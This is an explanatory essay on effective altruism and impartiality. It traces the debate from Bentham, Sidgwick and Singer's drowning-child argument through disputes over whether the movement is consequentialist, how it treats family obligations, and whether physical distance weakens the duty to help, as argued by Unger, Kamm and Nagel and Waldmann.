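# Effective altruism and impartiality: whether near and distant lives count equally, and what that means for family and community

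## What effective altruism, consequentialism and impartiality mean

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good with limited resources, and then acting on the answer. The name also covers the movement of donors, researchers and charities that has grown around the project since about 2009. *What is effective altruism?*, by Giving What We Can, gives a similar definition. Giving What We Can is one of the movement's oldest organisations, and its members pledge to give away a share of their income.

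Effective altruists usually count everyone's wellbeing equally wherever people live, and many also count it equally whenever they live. In everyday morality, though, few people see anything wrong with parents feeding their own children before other people's. Whether these two outlooks conflict depends on several ideas that are easy to confuse.

### Everyone to count for one

The idea that everyone counts equally is much older than effective altruism. Jeremy Bentham, the English legal reformer who founded utilitarianism (the doctrine that the best result is the one with the greatest total wellbeing, counting each person's equally), usually gets credit for the slogan "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". He gets it because his follower John Stuart Mill quoted the line as Bentham's. Nobody has found it in Bentham's writings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's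 *Notes to Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, and it may have been something he used to say. The closest written sentence is in his *Rationale of Judicial Evidence*, which Mill edited: "Every individual in the country tells for one; no individual for more than one." That sentence covers only the inhabitants of one country, a limit Mill's version doesn't have.

In *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874; seventh edition, 1907), the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick tries to argue for impartiality. He starts from a single life. A prudent person may prefer a present good to a later one because it is more certain, but not merely because it comes sooner, since "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". Sidgwick then extends this reasoning to humanity. One person's good is made up of the goods of different moments, and universal good is made up of the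 goods of all sentient beings. From "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", nobody's good matters more than anybody else's, unless there are grounds to expect more good in one case than in the other. He adds a further intuition, that a rational being ought to aim at good in general and not only at some part of it. From these two principles he derives his maxim of benevolence, that each person ought to regard the good of any other as much as his own, except where it is smaller, or harder to know or to secure.

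Sidgwick thought that careful reflection shows these principles to be as self-evident as an axiom of arithmetic, a status he denied to the duty to keep promises. But a reader can accept that all lives matter equally from the point of view of the universe without accepting that they must act from that point of view rather than their own. Sidgwick recognized this difficulty, and called the relation between reasonable self-love and benevolence the profoundest problem of ethics.

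Sidgwick also did not conclude that people should treat their children as they treat strangers. Critics of utilitarianism had read Bentham's slogan as an instruction to spread one's help evenly. In a passage that Ben-David quotes in *Security, Equality, Impartiality, and Bentham’s Dictum*, Sidgwick replied that the slogan is only about how to measure the general happiness, in which one person's happiness counts as much as another's of the same degree. He considered it a separate question which habits of giving produce the most happiness, and he believed that people generally do most good by looking after mainly those closest to them.

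### Singer's pond

The modern debate begins with *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972), a short essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. He wrote it in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into destitute refugees. Singer assumes that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. He then proposes that "if it is in our power to prevent something bad from happening ...".

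He calls this the strong version. The moderate version keeps the same frame and changes two of its parts. What we can prevent must now be "something very bad", and the duty holds only where we can prevent it "without thereby sacrificing anything morally significant". The pond illustrates the moderate version. Someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning in it. He ought to wade in and pull the child out, because muddy clothes are insignificant and the death of a child is very bad. (In later retellings, Singer's own among them, the cost is a pair of shoes.)

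Hardly anyone disputes that the passer-by should save the child in the pond, but many people resist the conclusion Singer draws from this. Neither version of his principle mentions distance, so it makes no difference whether the person in need is a neighbour's child ten yards away or a Bengali whose name the helper will never know. Nor does it matter how many other people could help. If a dozen bystanders are watching the child drown and doing nothing, the passer-by still has to wade in. Singer concludes that giving to famine relief is a duty rather than optional generosity, and that someone who buys new clothes to look well-dressed, when the old ones are warm enough, fails in that duty.

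Under the strong version, a person ought to keep giving until a further gift would cause as much suffering to the giver or the giver's dependants as it relieved elsewhere. Singer thinks this version is correct, though how much it demands is a separate dispute. He offered the moderate version only to show that even a principle he took to be undeniable would change how affluent people live. The philosopher John Arthur questioned what "morally significant" means, since someone could sincerely believe that dressing fashionably is significant. Singer partly conceded the point in a postscript, saying that the moderate principle binds people who admit they spend a lot on trifles but lets everyone else off too easily.

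Singer explains that sacrificing something of comparable importance means causing something else comparably bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote a comparable good. A person who believes that some acts are wrong whatever their results can therefore accept the principle. Singer leaned towards utilitarianism, but he wanted an argument that non-utilitarians could accept too.

### From an essay to a movement

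Most effective altruists trace their ideas to that essay, according to Levov's *Getting Good* (2026), which reports from one of the movement's conferences. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Balliol College, Oxford, was drawn to Singer's ideas and decided in 2009 to commit a large part of his income to effective charities. That November, he and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, launched Giving What We Can. Within a year, 64 people had joined and pledged a total of $21 million, according to the organization's *Our History*.

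A sister group, 80,000 Hours, followed in 2011 to advise people on careers that do good. Its name is roughly the number of hours in a working life. The two groups wanted a shared legal entity, and according to the *Timeline of effective altruism*, the people involved voted on 5 December 2011 to call it the "Centre for Effective Altruism". Giving What We Can dates the phrase to 2012. The label chosen for the umbrella charity soon became the name of the whole movement.

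The size of the movement depends on whom one counts. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* gives an undated count of 11,083 people who have pledged a tenth of their income. Singer writes of tens of thousands of people around the world in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026). Both figures are rough guides because the movement has no leader or membership roll. It grew steadily until 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the movement's best-known face and was later convicted of fraud. Attendance and attention have since recovered, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Artificial intelligence now gets the most emphasis, but Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, points out that global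 health and development has for years received much more money.

The attention has also brought hostility. White House staff accused the movement in a memo of preferring "shrimp over families". The accusation caricatures where the money goes, but it raises a real philosophical question about how much extra weight, if any, people should give their own families.

### The terms

*Consequentialism* is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are compared with those of the alternatives. Suppose a friend asks whether you like her new haircut, and you don't. A consequentialist judges each possible answer only by its results, including any damage to her trust in you, so the fact that "yes" would be a lie does not count against it in itself.

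Consequentialism does not specify what makes an outcome good. According to *welfarism*, an outcome's goodness depends only on the wellbeing of those in it. If a council fells an old oak, a welfarist counts the loss to the people who enjoyed it and the animals that lived in it, but does not consider the loss of the tree bad in itself. Utilitarianism combines consequentialism and welfarism with the view that the outcome with the greatest total wellbeing is best. A person can accept any of these three views without the others.

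*Impartiality* means giving equal weight to equal interests, regardless of who has them or how they are related to the person acting. An emergency nurse acts impartially when she treats the worst injured first, even though her neighbour is waiting with a sprained wrist. *Partiality* means giving extra weight to particular people's interests because of one's relationship to them, as when a man spends his Saturday helping his brother move house although a stranger needs the help more.

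The brother case leaves open whether the man had to help or was merely free to. A *special obligation* is a duty that a person owes to particular people and not to everyone. Parents have a duty to feed their own children but not every child in the street, though feeding other children may be kind. So a defender of partiality can make a modest claim, that we may favour those close to us, or a stronger one, that we owe it to them.

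Philosophers also distinguish two kinds of reasons behind such duties. An *agent-neutral* reason is the same for everyone, while an *agent-relative* reason refers back to the person who has it. If a small boy is lost and frightened in a supermarket, that is a reason for any shopper to help. That he is *my son* is a reason only for me, and it can't be stated without mentioning me. Now suppose two boys want the last place on a swimming course. If all reasons are agent-neutral, both fathers should want it to go to the boy who needs it more. If some reasons are agent-relative, each father may have good reason to want it for his own son.

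### Three claims that are easy to run together

When Levov first heard the pond story from Robinson, he bristled and asked why he should give money to "someone halfway across the world, with whom I have no connection". His complaint combines an objection about distance with one about the lack of a personal connection. People who raise these objections often have a third, that even if the stranger matters as much as anyone, it doesn't follow that they must do the most they can.

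Critics attack three claims. The *location claim* is that where or when a person lives does not in itself affect how much their interests matter. The *relationship claim* is that a person's relationship to me does not in itself affect how much weight I should give their interests. The *maximising claim* is that I must always do what is best overall.

Suppose a mother, Maya, can pay for one course of medicine. Three children have the same dangerous infection and the same chance of recovery: a stranger's child in the next street, a stranger's child on another continent, and Maya's daughter. The medicine would cost the same and be equally certain to arrive for each of them. If Maya accepts the location claim, distance gives her no reason to prefer the child in the next street to the child overseas. Likewise, if the medicine kept perfectly and the overseas child were going to fall ill in eighty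 years instead of today, the wait alone would be no reason to pass that child over.

Maya can toss a coin to decide which stranger to treat and still, without contradicting herself, treat her daughter before either of them, because her reason is that the girl is hers. If her daughter were on the other continent, on a school exchange, and the stranger's child were at the garden gate, Maya's reason to save her daughter would be exactly as strong. People mistake the bond for nearness because the two usually go together. The conclusion that Maya has no more reason to save her daughter than to save a stranger requires the relationship claim, which does not follow from the location claim.

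The maximising claim goes further by requiring people always to do what is best overall. Suppose that Maya's daughter is well, and that Maya could spend her savings treating one sick stranger after another until she had very little left. She may agree that every child matters equally, send money wherever it cures the most, and still keep some for a holiday. That is a mistake only if the maximising claim is true. Now suppose that her daughter is ill and the same money would cure two strangers. Someone who accepts the relationship claim, and thinks that benefits to different people add up, will judge it better to cure the two. Only the maximising claim turns that judgement into a duty to let the daughter go without. It is much harder to accept the maximising claim without the relationship claim, because someone who must always bring about the impartially best result can give weight to "she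 is mine" only as a means to that result.

Singer's argument assumes less than his critics sometimes suppose. Everyone his passer-by might save is a stranger to him, and even the nearby child in the essay is a neighbour's, not his own. The strong principle also wouldn't require Maya to give up her daughter's cure to save one stranger's child, because her daughter's life is plainly of comparable moral importance. With two strangers, or twenty, the answer depends on how one interprets "comparable", which Singer left partly to his readers.

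His own view goes further. In the postscript he denies that people may give greater weight to their own interests simply because they are their own, since "some element of impartiality or universalizability" belongs to the notion of a moral judgement. Impartiality and universalizability are not equivalent. Universalizability requires that like cases be treated alike. In Sidgwick's formulation, if it would be wrong for B to treat A in a certain way, it cannot be right for A to treat B that way merely because they are different people. The rule that all parents should put their own children first passes this test. It gives Maya and the mother overseas the same duty, each to her own child, so neither claims a privilege that she denies to the other. Giving equal weight to equal interests is a much stronger demand, and Sidgwick needed his separate axiom of benevolence to reach it. A defender of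 family loyalty can therefore accept universalizability in full and still reject the relationship claim.

So a person can give to the most effective charities anywhere in the world and still put her own children first every time. Whether that position withstands objections is a separate question. The next topic is whether effective altruism presupposes consequentialism, which MacAskill's own definition of the project bears on. The report then covers the location claim, first across distance and then across centuries, followed by the adding up of lives and the maximising claim. The relationship claim comes last, for family and friends and then for community and country.

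## Is effective altruism a consequentialist doctrine?

Critics often treat effective altruism as utilitarianism under a newer name. In September 2026, as the American press was discovering the movement, the blogger Noah Smith wrote about it in a column called *The problem(s) with utilitarianism* (2026). MacAskill thinks it is a mistake to equate the two. Whether he is right matters because a consequentialist accepts that we should always do the most good we can, while someone who has merely joined a project has accepted much less.

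### A project and not a theory of duty

MacAskill led the work on a definition that most leaders of the movement have endorsed. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) restates it more precisely as two projects. The intellectual project is to use evidence and argument to find out how to do as much good as possible with "a given unit of resources". The practical project is to use the findings to try to improve the world. Neither is a claim about what anybody ought to do. By contrast, Singer's 2015 definition started from the idea that "we should do the most good we can" and added that a fully ethical life involves doing so.

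People can do more good by devoting more resources to it or by making better use of what they already devote. Because MacAskill's definition refers to "a given unit of resources", it covers only the second. It includes a woman who gives away £500 a year after looking hard for the place where it will help most, but not a man who gives half his income to whichever charity's fundraiser comes to his door.

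MacAskill understands "the good" in impartial and welfarist terms. On his account, if two possible worlds contain the same finite set of people, and the people in the first can be paired one-to-one with people in the second who have the same wellbeing, the two worlds are equally good. Pummer and MacAskill (2019) give an example in their encyclopedia entry *Effective Altruism*. An outcome in which Anya has 1 unit of wellbeing, Basilio 10 and Chloe 100 is exactly as good as one in which Chloe has 1, Anya 10 and Basilio 100.

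This condition is weaker than utilitarianism. Suppose that in another outcome all three have 37 units. The total is still 111, so a utilitarian thinks this outcome is as good as the others, while someone who cares about equality thinks it is better. Both satisfy MacAskill's condition. He also calls the condition tentative and says he would revise the definition if the community came to think that doing the most good might involve promoting something other than wellbeing.

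Like consequentialists, effective altruists compare outcomes, prefer more good to less, and give each person's wellbeing equal weight. But the definition of effective altruism leaves out three utilitarian claims: that people must give up their own interests whenever others would gain more, that a good end justifies any means, and that the good is the sum of wellbeing. Pummer and MacAskill explicitly exclude the second claim by adding the words "without violating constraints". A constraint is a rule, such as the rule against stealing, that binds people even when breaking it would produce a better result. They call it a "category mistake" to identify effective altruism with utilitarianism, because utilitarianism is a theory, which can be true or false, while effective altruism is a project that people can choose whether to take up.

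MacAskill acknowledges that he designed the concept to fit what effective altruists already do and to be useful to people with many different moral views. He also drew on a 2015 poll of the movement's leaders, in which 80 per cent thought the definition should not say how much people must sacrifice and 12.5 per cent thought it should. Giving What We Can had also found that presenting its pledge as an opportunity persuaded far more people than presenting it as an obligation. These are sensible reasons for choosing a definition, but they can't show that what effective altruists do makes sense without a theory of duty behind it.

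### Whether the movement can do without duties

In *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, the philosopher Brian Berkey thinks that effective altruism can't do without a duty to help strangers. Effective altruists criticise the rich for spending heavily on luxuries, and donors for favouring opera houses and wealthy universities over the global poor. Berkey argues that the first criticism has no basis if nobody has a duty to help strangers, and that the second has none if a donor who truly loves opera has no duty to look further. Berkey also considers a weaker duty, to give effectively if one gives at all, but finds that it excuses anyone who is attached to the less effective cause.

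He therefore lists four core commitments: people's needs and interests give others strong reasons to act; everyone's interests matter equally wherever they live; evidence should guide efforts to help; and well-off people have at least some unconditional obligation to contribute. In his view, a multimillionaire who gives a thousandth of her income to superb charities cannot plausibly call herself an effective altruist. He also doubts that a social movement could hold together if its members thought its values were optional, and finds it hard to imagine anyone in the civil rights movement thinking that way.

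One reply is that members of a project can hold moral beliefs that the project does not include. A doctor may think that parents who refuse vaccines do wrong, but that doesn't make medicine a theory of parental duty. The current introduction on the movement's main website, *Effective altruism in depth*, also supports MacAskill's view of who belongs. It counts anyone who applies the movement's principles as taking part, however little time or money they want to give, and so includes Berkey's multimillionaire. Berkey may be right about why effective altruists feel that their cause is urgent, but that doesn't settle what a newcomer has to believe.

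Even if Berkey is right that effective altruism needs duties, it doesn't follow that it needs consequentialism. He himself doesn't identify it with utilitarianism. People can count everyone's interests equally when they choose a charity and still hold that it would be wrong to rob a rich neighbour to give more. They can also favour the worse off. Berkey finds it plausible that it is better for two people to have 20 and 50 units of wellbeing than 15 and 56, although the total is 70 in the first case and 71 in the second.

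### Whether the method brings the theory with it

Some people inside the movement accept the consequentialist label that MacAskill refuses. *Welfarist, Maximizing Consequentialism (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, a 2025 post on the movement's online forum, describes effective altruism in those terms. The post uses "consequentialism" for any view that judges actions mainly by their effects on the world, and treats it as a matter of degree. On this account, most effective altruists are slightly non-consequentialist, because they think it wrong to murder innocent people even for a certain benefit. The post says this rarely matters in practice, since GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has never had to consider one that carries out assassinations. It also concedes that effective altruists generally think people should visit their own mothers in the nursing home rather than give those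 visits to the loneliest resident.

If consequentialism means that rightness depends *only* on results, people with these scruples are not consequentialists. The post and MacAskill therefore disagree less than their labels suggest. Both hold that effective altruists decide where to send help mainly by comparing outcomes, and that most of them also accept other moral rules. The Centre for Effective Altruism takes the same middle position. Its *Core EA principles* puts "consequentialism" on a second list of principles, in which the Centre has less confidence. The Centre explains it as being "principally concerned with the outcomes of our interventions", and warns against reasoning that the ends justify the means.

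Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, makes a more radical charge in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021). She rejects the claim that effective altruism is "independent of any theoretical commitments". She is willing to set aside whether every effective altruist must be a consequentialist, because she thinks talk of doing the "most good" is confused. If charities don't produce more or less of some single thing called good, then no one, whatever their moral theory, can properly rank charities by how much good they do.

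Crary is right that the project is not neutral. MacAskill's definition excludes views on which art or biodiversity matters in itself, and views on which a compatriot's wellbeing counts for more than a foreigner's. He also thinks the community is unlikely to work on an injustice if it could do more good elsewhere. Even the leaders were less sure about including impartiality and welfarism in the definition than about leaving out duties. In the 2015 poll, 52.5 per cent wanted them included and 25 per cent did not.

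Some philosophers, including Philippa Foot, have doubted that an outcome can be simply good, as opposed to good for someone. Pummer and MacAskill reply that effective altruists need only the idea of benefiting others, which any plausible moral theory includes. *Effective Justice* (Crisp and Pummer 2020) repeats a well-known example in which we can see which option helps more without a theory of value. The same $40,000 could train one guide dog for one blind person, or pay for surgery that reverses the effects of trachoma, an eye disease, in more than a thousand people, each of whom would benefit at least as much.

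The comparison gets much harder when the options are preventing malaria deaths, sparing hens from factory farms and ensuring that people exist in the far future. Pummer and MacAskill accept that these may be incommensurable, meaning that the best option of one kind is neither better nor worse than the best of another, nor equal to it. They admit that effective altruism would have little scope if most benefits to different people were incommensurable, but they find it implausible that most are. So Crary's objection has more force when effective altruists rank whole causes than when they compare two treatments for the same disease.

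### How little a supporter has to believe

Crisp and Pummer also propose three claims as the minimum someone must accept to justify the movement's central recommendation, which is to do the most good with whatever one devotes to helping others, within any constraints there may be.

1. *Impartial Altruism*: you have a reason to benefit all others, whatever their race or gender and whatever their relation to you.
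2. *Maximizing Altruism*: when you have reason to benefit certain people, a larger benefit gives you a stronger reason, and the largest possible benefit the strongest, if nothing else differs.
3. *Practical relevance*: the impartial reason at least sometimes outweighs all your other reasons.

Most people already accept the second claim at home, since parents choosing between equally expensive birthday presents try to pick the one their child will enjoy most. Effective altruists extend it to strangers. None of this requires consequentialism. W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century critic of utilitarianism, held that people have several basic duties, including beneficence and keeping promises. Crisp and Pummer say he accepted a principle of this sort. The people who must reject the minimal view are egoists, who deny that other people's interests give them reasons, and those who think that ties to particular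 people always take priority.

Because the minimal view demands so little, it settles few real cases. Suppose a woman gives £1,000 to the hospice that nursed her dying father, although the money would do more good elsewhere. MacAskill had earlier called giving on the basis of such connections "arbitrary" and "unfair". Crisp and Pummer point out that their view is consistent with the connection directly justifying her gift. On the minimal view, she has a reason to give to the better charity, but it remains open whether that reason outweighs her others. MacAskill considered including a similar claim in his definition, that everyone has *some* reason to do as much good as possible, but decided that it was too weak to be interesting.

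Many effective altruists return to Singer's pond to argue that people have a duty to help, not just a reason. Consequentialists can argue most directly that, because people must always bring about the best outcome, they must save the child and also give where it helps most. But far more people agree about the child than accept that principle. In *The Rules of Rescue* (2023), Pummer tries to derive a duty from the example without the principle. He says that the child's danger gives the passer-by a "requiring reason", a fact that makes helping obligatory unless something strong enough, such as a great sacrifice by the rescuer, counts against it. He then argues that each life people could save by giving also creates such a reason, that these reasons add up, and that the considerations against helping are not strong enough to outweigh them all. He concludes that many people must spend at least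 a tenth of their time and money helping others as cost-effectively as they can.

Sinclair, in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, doubts that the pond supports the first step. He argues that a passer-by who understands one particular child's plight but leaves the child to drown fails to recognise that child's worth. Sinclair contrasts him with a commuter who cycles beside a river without noticing a five-year-old slipping through a school's faulty gate towards the water. The cyclist has warned the authorities for years that this would happen, and he would have seen the child if he had been on the lookout. Yet his failure to save the child does not seem wrong in the same way. Sinclair thinks that people who don't give to charity usually resemble the cyclist, because they know that children are dying but have no particular child before them. Inattention can also be wrong,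 as when a parent never checks on a child in the bath, but parents have a recognised responsibility to look. Sinclair concludes that effective altruists need a deeper moral theory to show that everyone has a similar responsibility for strangers.

The example may not support so strong a conclusion. The cyclist could not act on what he had not seen, whereas someone who reads a reliable charity's appeal can act at once. If the cyclist had known that a £20 latch would keep a child out of the river, and had not bothered to buy it, most people would blame him, even though he never saw a child in danger. Even if a deeper theory is needed, it need not be consequentialist. Sinclair's own account explains duties by what it takes to recognise other people's worth, which is not a consequentialist explanation.

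### What the movement says about family

The movement's own statements have usually treated concern for family as separate from effective altruism. A 2022 introduction on its main website listed "impartial altruism" as one of four values that summed up effective altruism. Under this value, it is reasonable to have special concern for one's own family, friends and life, but people who are trying to do as much good as possible should give everyone's interests equal weight, wherever and whenever they live.

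Other versions word the concession differently. 80,000 Hours' *Four values at the heart of effective altruism* (2022) uses the phrase "reasonable and good", while Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Our Values* describes concern for one's own family, friends or nation as easy and "understandable". The difference matters because "understandable" is a word people use for weaknesses, and they usually admire a parent's devotion.

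The website's current list has a principle called "impartiality" instead, and no longer includes the sentence about family. Under this principle, effective altruists aim to help those who need it most, without giving extra weight to anyone solely because they are similar or geographically close. This is close to the location claim but does not address the relationship claim.

The Centre for Effective Altruism keeps the old limit in another form by applying impartiality only to "the resources we choose to devote to altruism". That phrase is missing from the principles in its *CEA press kit*, last updated in November 2026. But the Centre also says there that effective altruism does not oblige people to give to charity or set an amount, and that many people who align with it care about rights, freedom, inequality and personal virtue for their own sake. The omission therefore seems to be an editorial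 change rather than a stricter position on families.

### What members believe

Effective altruists don't have to be consequentialists, but most who have a view seem to be. The movement's 2017 survey, which drew 1,843 people, asked which moral philosophy, if any, they leaned towards. MacAskill reports that 52.8 per cent chose utilitarianism and 12.6 per cent another form of consequentialism. Another 5.2 per cent chose virtue ethics, which centres on good character, and 3.9 per cent deontology, which centres on duties and constraints. The other 25.5 per cent had no opinion or didn't know the terms. Berkey gives similar figures from the 2015 survey, in which 56 per cent were utilitarians, 13 per cent other consequentialists and 8 per cent deontologists or virtue ethicists. He compares these with a survey of academic philosophers, in which 25.9 per cent leaned towards deontology and 18.2 per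 cent towards virtue ethics.

These numbers are rough. The 2017 survey was open to anyone, so the sample wasn't random, and one respondent told MacAskill he had taken "utilitarianism" to mean any moral theory that a utility function can represent. Both surveys are also around a decade old, and the movement has grown a great deal since.

The same surveys asked whether effective altruism was more an opportunity or an obligation. In 2017, 56.5 per cent chose obligation or moral duty and 37.7 per cent chose opportunity. In 2015, when people could also answer "both", 42 per cent did so, 34 per cent chose opportunity and 21 per cent chose obligation. So most members felt some duty, as Berkey would expect, but over a third in each survey did not report one. The majority's moral views still matter, because MacAskill's definition leaves much open, including how to weigh benefits to different people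 against one another, and a largely consequentialist membership is likely to settle those questions in a consequentialist way.

### What turns on the label

Suppose Maya puts a tenth of her salary aside for doing good. On MacAskill's weak reading of effective altruism, impartiality applies only to that tenth. She pays for her daughter's music lessons out of the rest, and effective altruists as such have no objection to that. A conflict arises only if she wants to use the tenth for something like a new roof at her nephew's school. She may still pay for the roof, but she can't call it the most good she could have done with the money. If she owes her family something, the conflict is smaller still, because Pummer and MacAskill count duties to put family and friends ahead of strangers among the constraints that effective altruism must respect.

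The weak reading avoids a clash with family largely by definition, and it gives Maya no guidance on why she should set aside a tenth rather than a fiftieth, or nothing. Berkey's version gives her some guidance, since it requires her to contribute enough to show that she takes strangers' interests seriously but lets her keep a substantial part of her resources for the people she loves.

The strong reading is consequentialist and allows no separate budget. The music lessons, Maya's free Saturdays and her choice of job all compete with whatever would help strangers most. She may put her daughter first only when this produces the best results overall, perhaps because children do better when their own parents are devoted to them.

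## Does physical distance weaken the duty to help?

The principle that Singer proposed in 1972 takes no account of distance, so the duty to help is the same whether a person is ten yards or ten thousand miles away. In *Outsiders* (2004), he remarked that as far as he knew nobody had disputed this claim about distance as such. His critics had mostly objected to the idea that we owe a stranger as much as a neighbour's child, and had defended special obligations to family, friends and fellow citizens, which are based on relationships rather than distance.

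Singer had overlooked Frances Kamm, who had already argued in print that nearness can matter in itself and returned to the subject two chapters later in the same book. Everyday morality also seems to conflict with Singer's view. Hartford (2021) points out in *Fellow Strangers* that most people would think it depraved to ignore someone starving on their doorstep, but see donating to starving people abroad as optional. The same attitude affects how governments treat refugees. If nearness creates duties, the countries next to a war owe its refugees the most, even when richer countries further away could do more. This attitude also gives refugees a reason to risk dangerous journeys, since arriving strengthens their claim to help.

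### What usually comes with distance

People who feel less obliged to help a faraway stranger may be responding to factors that tend to accompany distance rather than to distance itself. Help may be less certain to arrive or may cost more, the need is less vivid, more people could step in, and the stranger is less likely to belong to the helper's community.

An impartial view can give full weight to certainty and cost, because both affect how much good help does. Singer accepts that distance can make aid less certain to reach the right person and help them, and that this can change what we ought to do. But uncertainty is an equally good reason to avoid an unreliable charity nearby. Cost is often a reason to help the distant stranger since, as Hartford notes, a dollar goes much further in some economies than in others.

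On an impartial view, the number of possible helpers matters only if it changes what one's own help adds. If a lifeguard is already pulling a drowning child out of the water, a passer-by who wades in adds nothing. If the other bystanders do nothing, as in Singer's essay, the child needs the passer-by as much as if nobody else were there. Likewise, a charity's appeal may go to a million people, but when the charity is short of money, each further gift helps someone whom nobody else would have helped.

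Defenders of partiality think shared membership in a community is itself a reason to help, but an impartial view cannot treat it as one. Either way, membership can't explain why we feel we must save the child in the pond, because the child is a stranger. As Hartford observes, the duty seems no weaker if we move the scene to a foreign country.

The remaining factor is vividness, which an impartial view gives no weight, because a person's life is no less worth saving when their distress is less gripping to watch. Hartford also discusses a related feeling, that helping one distant child is futile because so many others will still die. Rescuing the child at the pond feels complete, but it leaves the world's other endangered children no safer, just as a donation that saves one child does.

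### Unger's method

The philosopher Peter Unger examined whether any such difference justifies our reactions. In the second chapter of *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), he compares two cases. In the *Vintage Sedan*, you are driving a restored car when you find a man with a badly wounded leg. He will lose the leg unless you drive him to a hospital fifty miles away, but his blood would ruin your leather seats, which would cost more than $5,000 to repair. You drive off, and he loses the leg. In the *Envelope*, you receive a letter from UNICEF, the UN children's fund, and correctly believe that a cheque for $100 would prevent more than thirty children from dying soon, but you throw the letter away and they die.

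Most people judge the driver's conduct very seriously wrong and see nothing wrong in throwing the letter away. Unger finds this puzzling because the obvious differences between the cases should make the driver's conduct seem less wrong. Helping would have cost the driver over fifty times as much, and only one person stood to benefit, who risked losing a leg and not his life. The wounded man was also an adult who had cut himself while trespassing, whereas the children had done nothing to cause their situation.

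Unger varies the remaining differences between the cases one at a time to find out what could justify the usual verdicts. He checks whether each change alters the reaction, and also asks whether, on reflection, that sort of difference should matter morally.

Unger tests whether distance explains why refusing to help a wounded man nearby seems worse than ignoring a charity's appeal for distant children. In the *CB Radios*, the wounded man is miles away and calls for help over a short-range radio, and refusing still seems seriously wrong. In the *Bungalow Compound*, the charity's letter reaches someone who is staying close to the children it would help, and throwing it away still seems acceptable. Unger concludes that distance does not explain the difference.

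Unger thinks that much of the explanation lies in how conspicuous the need is, which depends on more than how clearly we see it. A shabby man lying in a gloomy New York street may be in plain view and still attract little attention, while a well-dressed man in the same trouble, somewhere nobody expects it, would attract a great deal. In Unger's view, conspicuousness has little moral weight. He compares himself to an abolitionist talking to an ordinary white Southerner before the American Civil War. The Southerner would be shocked if a man knocked another white man unconscious for no reason, yet he saw nothing wrong in slavery. Slavery was no less wrong because its wrongness was not obvious to him.

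The puzzle alone does not establish Unger's conclusion, since, as he acknowledges, someone could make the two verdicts consistent by deciding that the driver did nothing wrong. He rejects this because the driver's conduct seems so clearly wrong. His argument therefore relies on trusting our reaction to the *Sedan* but not to the *Envelope*, and he needs his explanation about conspicuousness to justify treating them differently.

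### Kamm's reply

Kamm objects to the inference from Unger's cases. Under what she calls the principle of contextual interaction, a factor can matter in one setting and not in another. Flipping a light switch does nothing when the fuse has blown, but that doesn't mean the switch never controls the lamp. Likewise, nearness might add nothing to a duty when thousands of other people have received the same letter, but still add something when only one person can help. In *CB Radios*, the driver may have a strong duty for a different reason, perhaps because the wounded man has appealed to him directly and has nobody else to turn to. If so, the example cannot show whether being near would have made his duty stronger.

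Kamm tests whether distance matters by comparing cases that are alike in every other respect. In *Near Alone*, a visitor to a foreign country walks past a pond where many children are drowning. Only she sees them, and only she can help. If she puts the $500 in her pocket into a machine, it will certainly scoop one child out. In *Far Alone*, the children are drowning in a distant part of the same country. Only she knows about them, and putting $500 into a machine will again certainly save one. Kamm thinks the visitor's duty to help is stronger in *Near Alone*.

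One such pair is enough for her purposes, because Unger and Singer claim that distance *never* matters in itself, and a single well-matched pair in which it does matter refutes that claim. Even if Unger produced fifty pairs in which distance made no difference, it might still matter in another setting.

The asymmetry is logically sound, but it makes Kamm's argument depend heavily on readers sharing one reaction and on the two cases being equal apart from distance. It is unclear whether they are, because the visitor *sees* the children in the pond but only *knows about* the distant ones, so the cases also differ in vividness. Giving her a live video of the distant pond could fix this. Many people who feel a difference between the original cases may then feel much less of one.

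Kamm also needs to explain why nearness should matter. According to a University of Southampton introduction to the debate, her answer is that close things loom larger than distant ones from a human perspective, and that morality permits people to act from that perspective. In her view, those who do so acquire strong duties to the people near them. Distant people are not worth less on this view, so Kamm can accept the location claim and still deny that equal interests always create equal duties. Someone who shares Singer's view will reply that the greater apparent importance of near things is an illusion that moral reasoning should correct.

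Even if Kamm is right, her pair of cases gives little support to someone who prefers a food bank across town to a malaria charity overseas. The visitor in *Near Alone* is standing beside the pond, but with either charity, a donor at home is not beside anyone who would receive her money.

Philosophers have usually asked whether we have a stronger duty to help strangers just because they are physically near us. Kamm questions this framing in *The new problem of distance in morality*, suggesting that the distance between the victim and the helper's possessions might also matter. Suppose a woman in Glasgow owns a boat on a Kenyan lake, and someone is drowning beside it. On this view, she may have a stronger duty to let rescuers use the boat than if it were moored elsewhere, even though she is far away.

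### What people judge when only distance changes

The psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann tested whether ordinary people share the reaction that Kamm relies on. *Deconfounding Distance Effects in Judgments of Moral Obligation* (2013) reports five experiments that separate distance from three factors that usually accompany it: how directly the helper learns of the need, whether helper and victim belong to the same group, and how effective the help would be. Once they controlled for these factors, distance did not affect how strongly people thought the helper was obliged to act.

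Because they found no effect of distance, they used Bayesian as well as conventional statistics. A conventional significance test may miss an effect because the sample is too small. A Bayesian test compares how well the data fit the hypotheses of no effect and some effect, so it can provide evidence that distance makes no difference.

*Spatial Distance, Availability of Means, and Moral Obligation Judgments* (2013) describes an experiment about a thief who is about to rob someone in a public square. One bystander stands right beside the victim and another on the far side of the square, and both notice the danger. When the bystanders had to walk over to give a warning, participants thought the nearer one had the stronger obligation. When both could send the victim a text message, the difference disappeared. The nearer bystander's extra duty therefore seems to have come from his better chance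 of arriving in time. The experiment involved distances of tens of metres, though, not the ten thousand miles in Singer's example.

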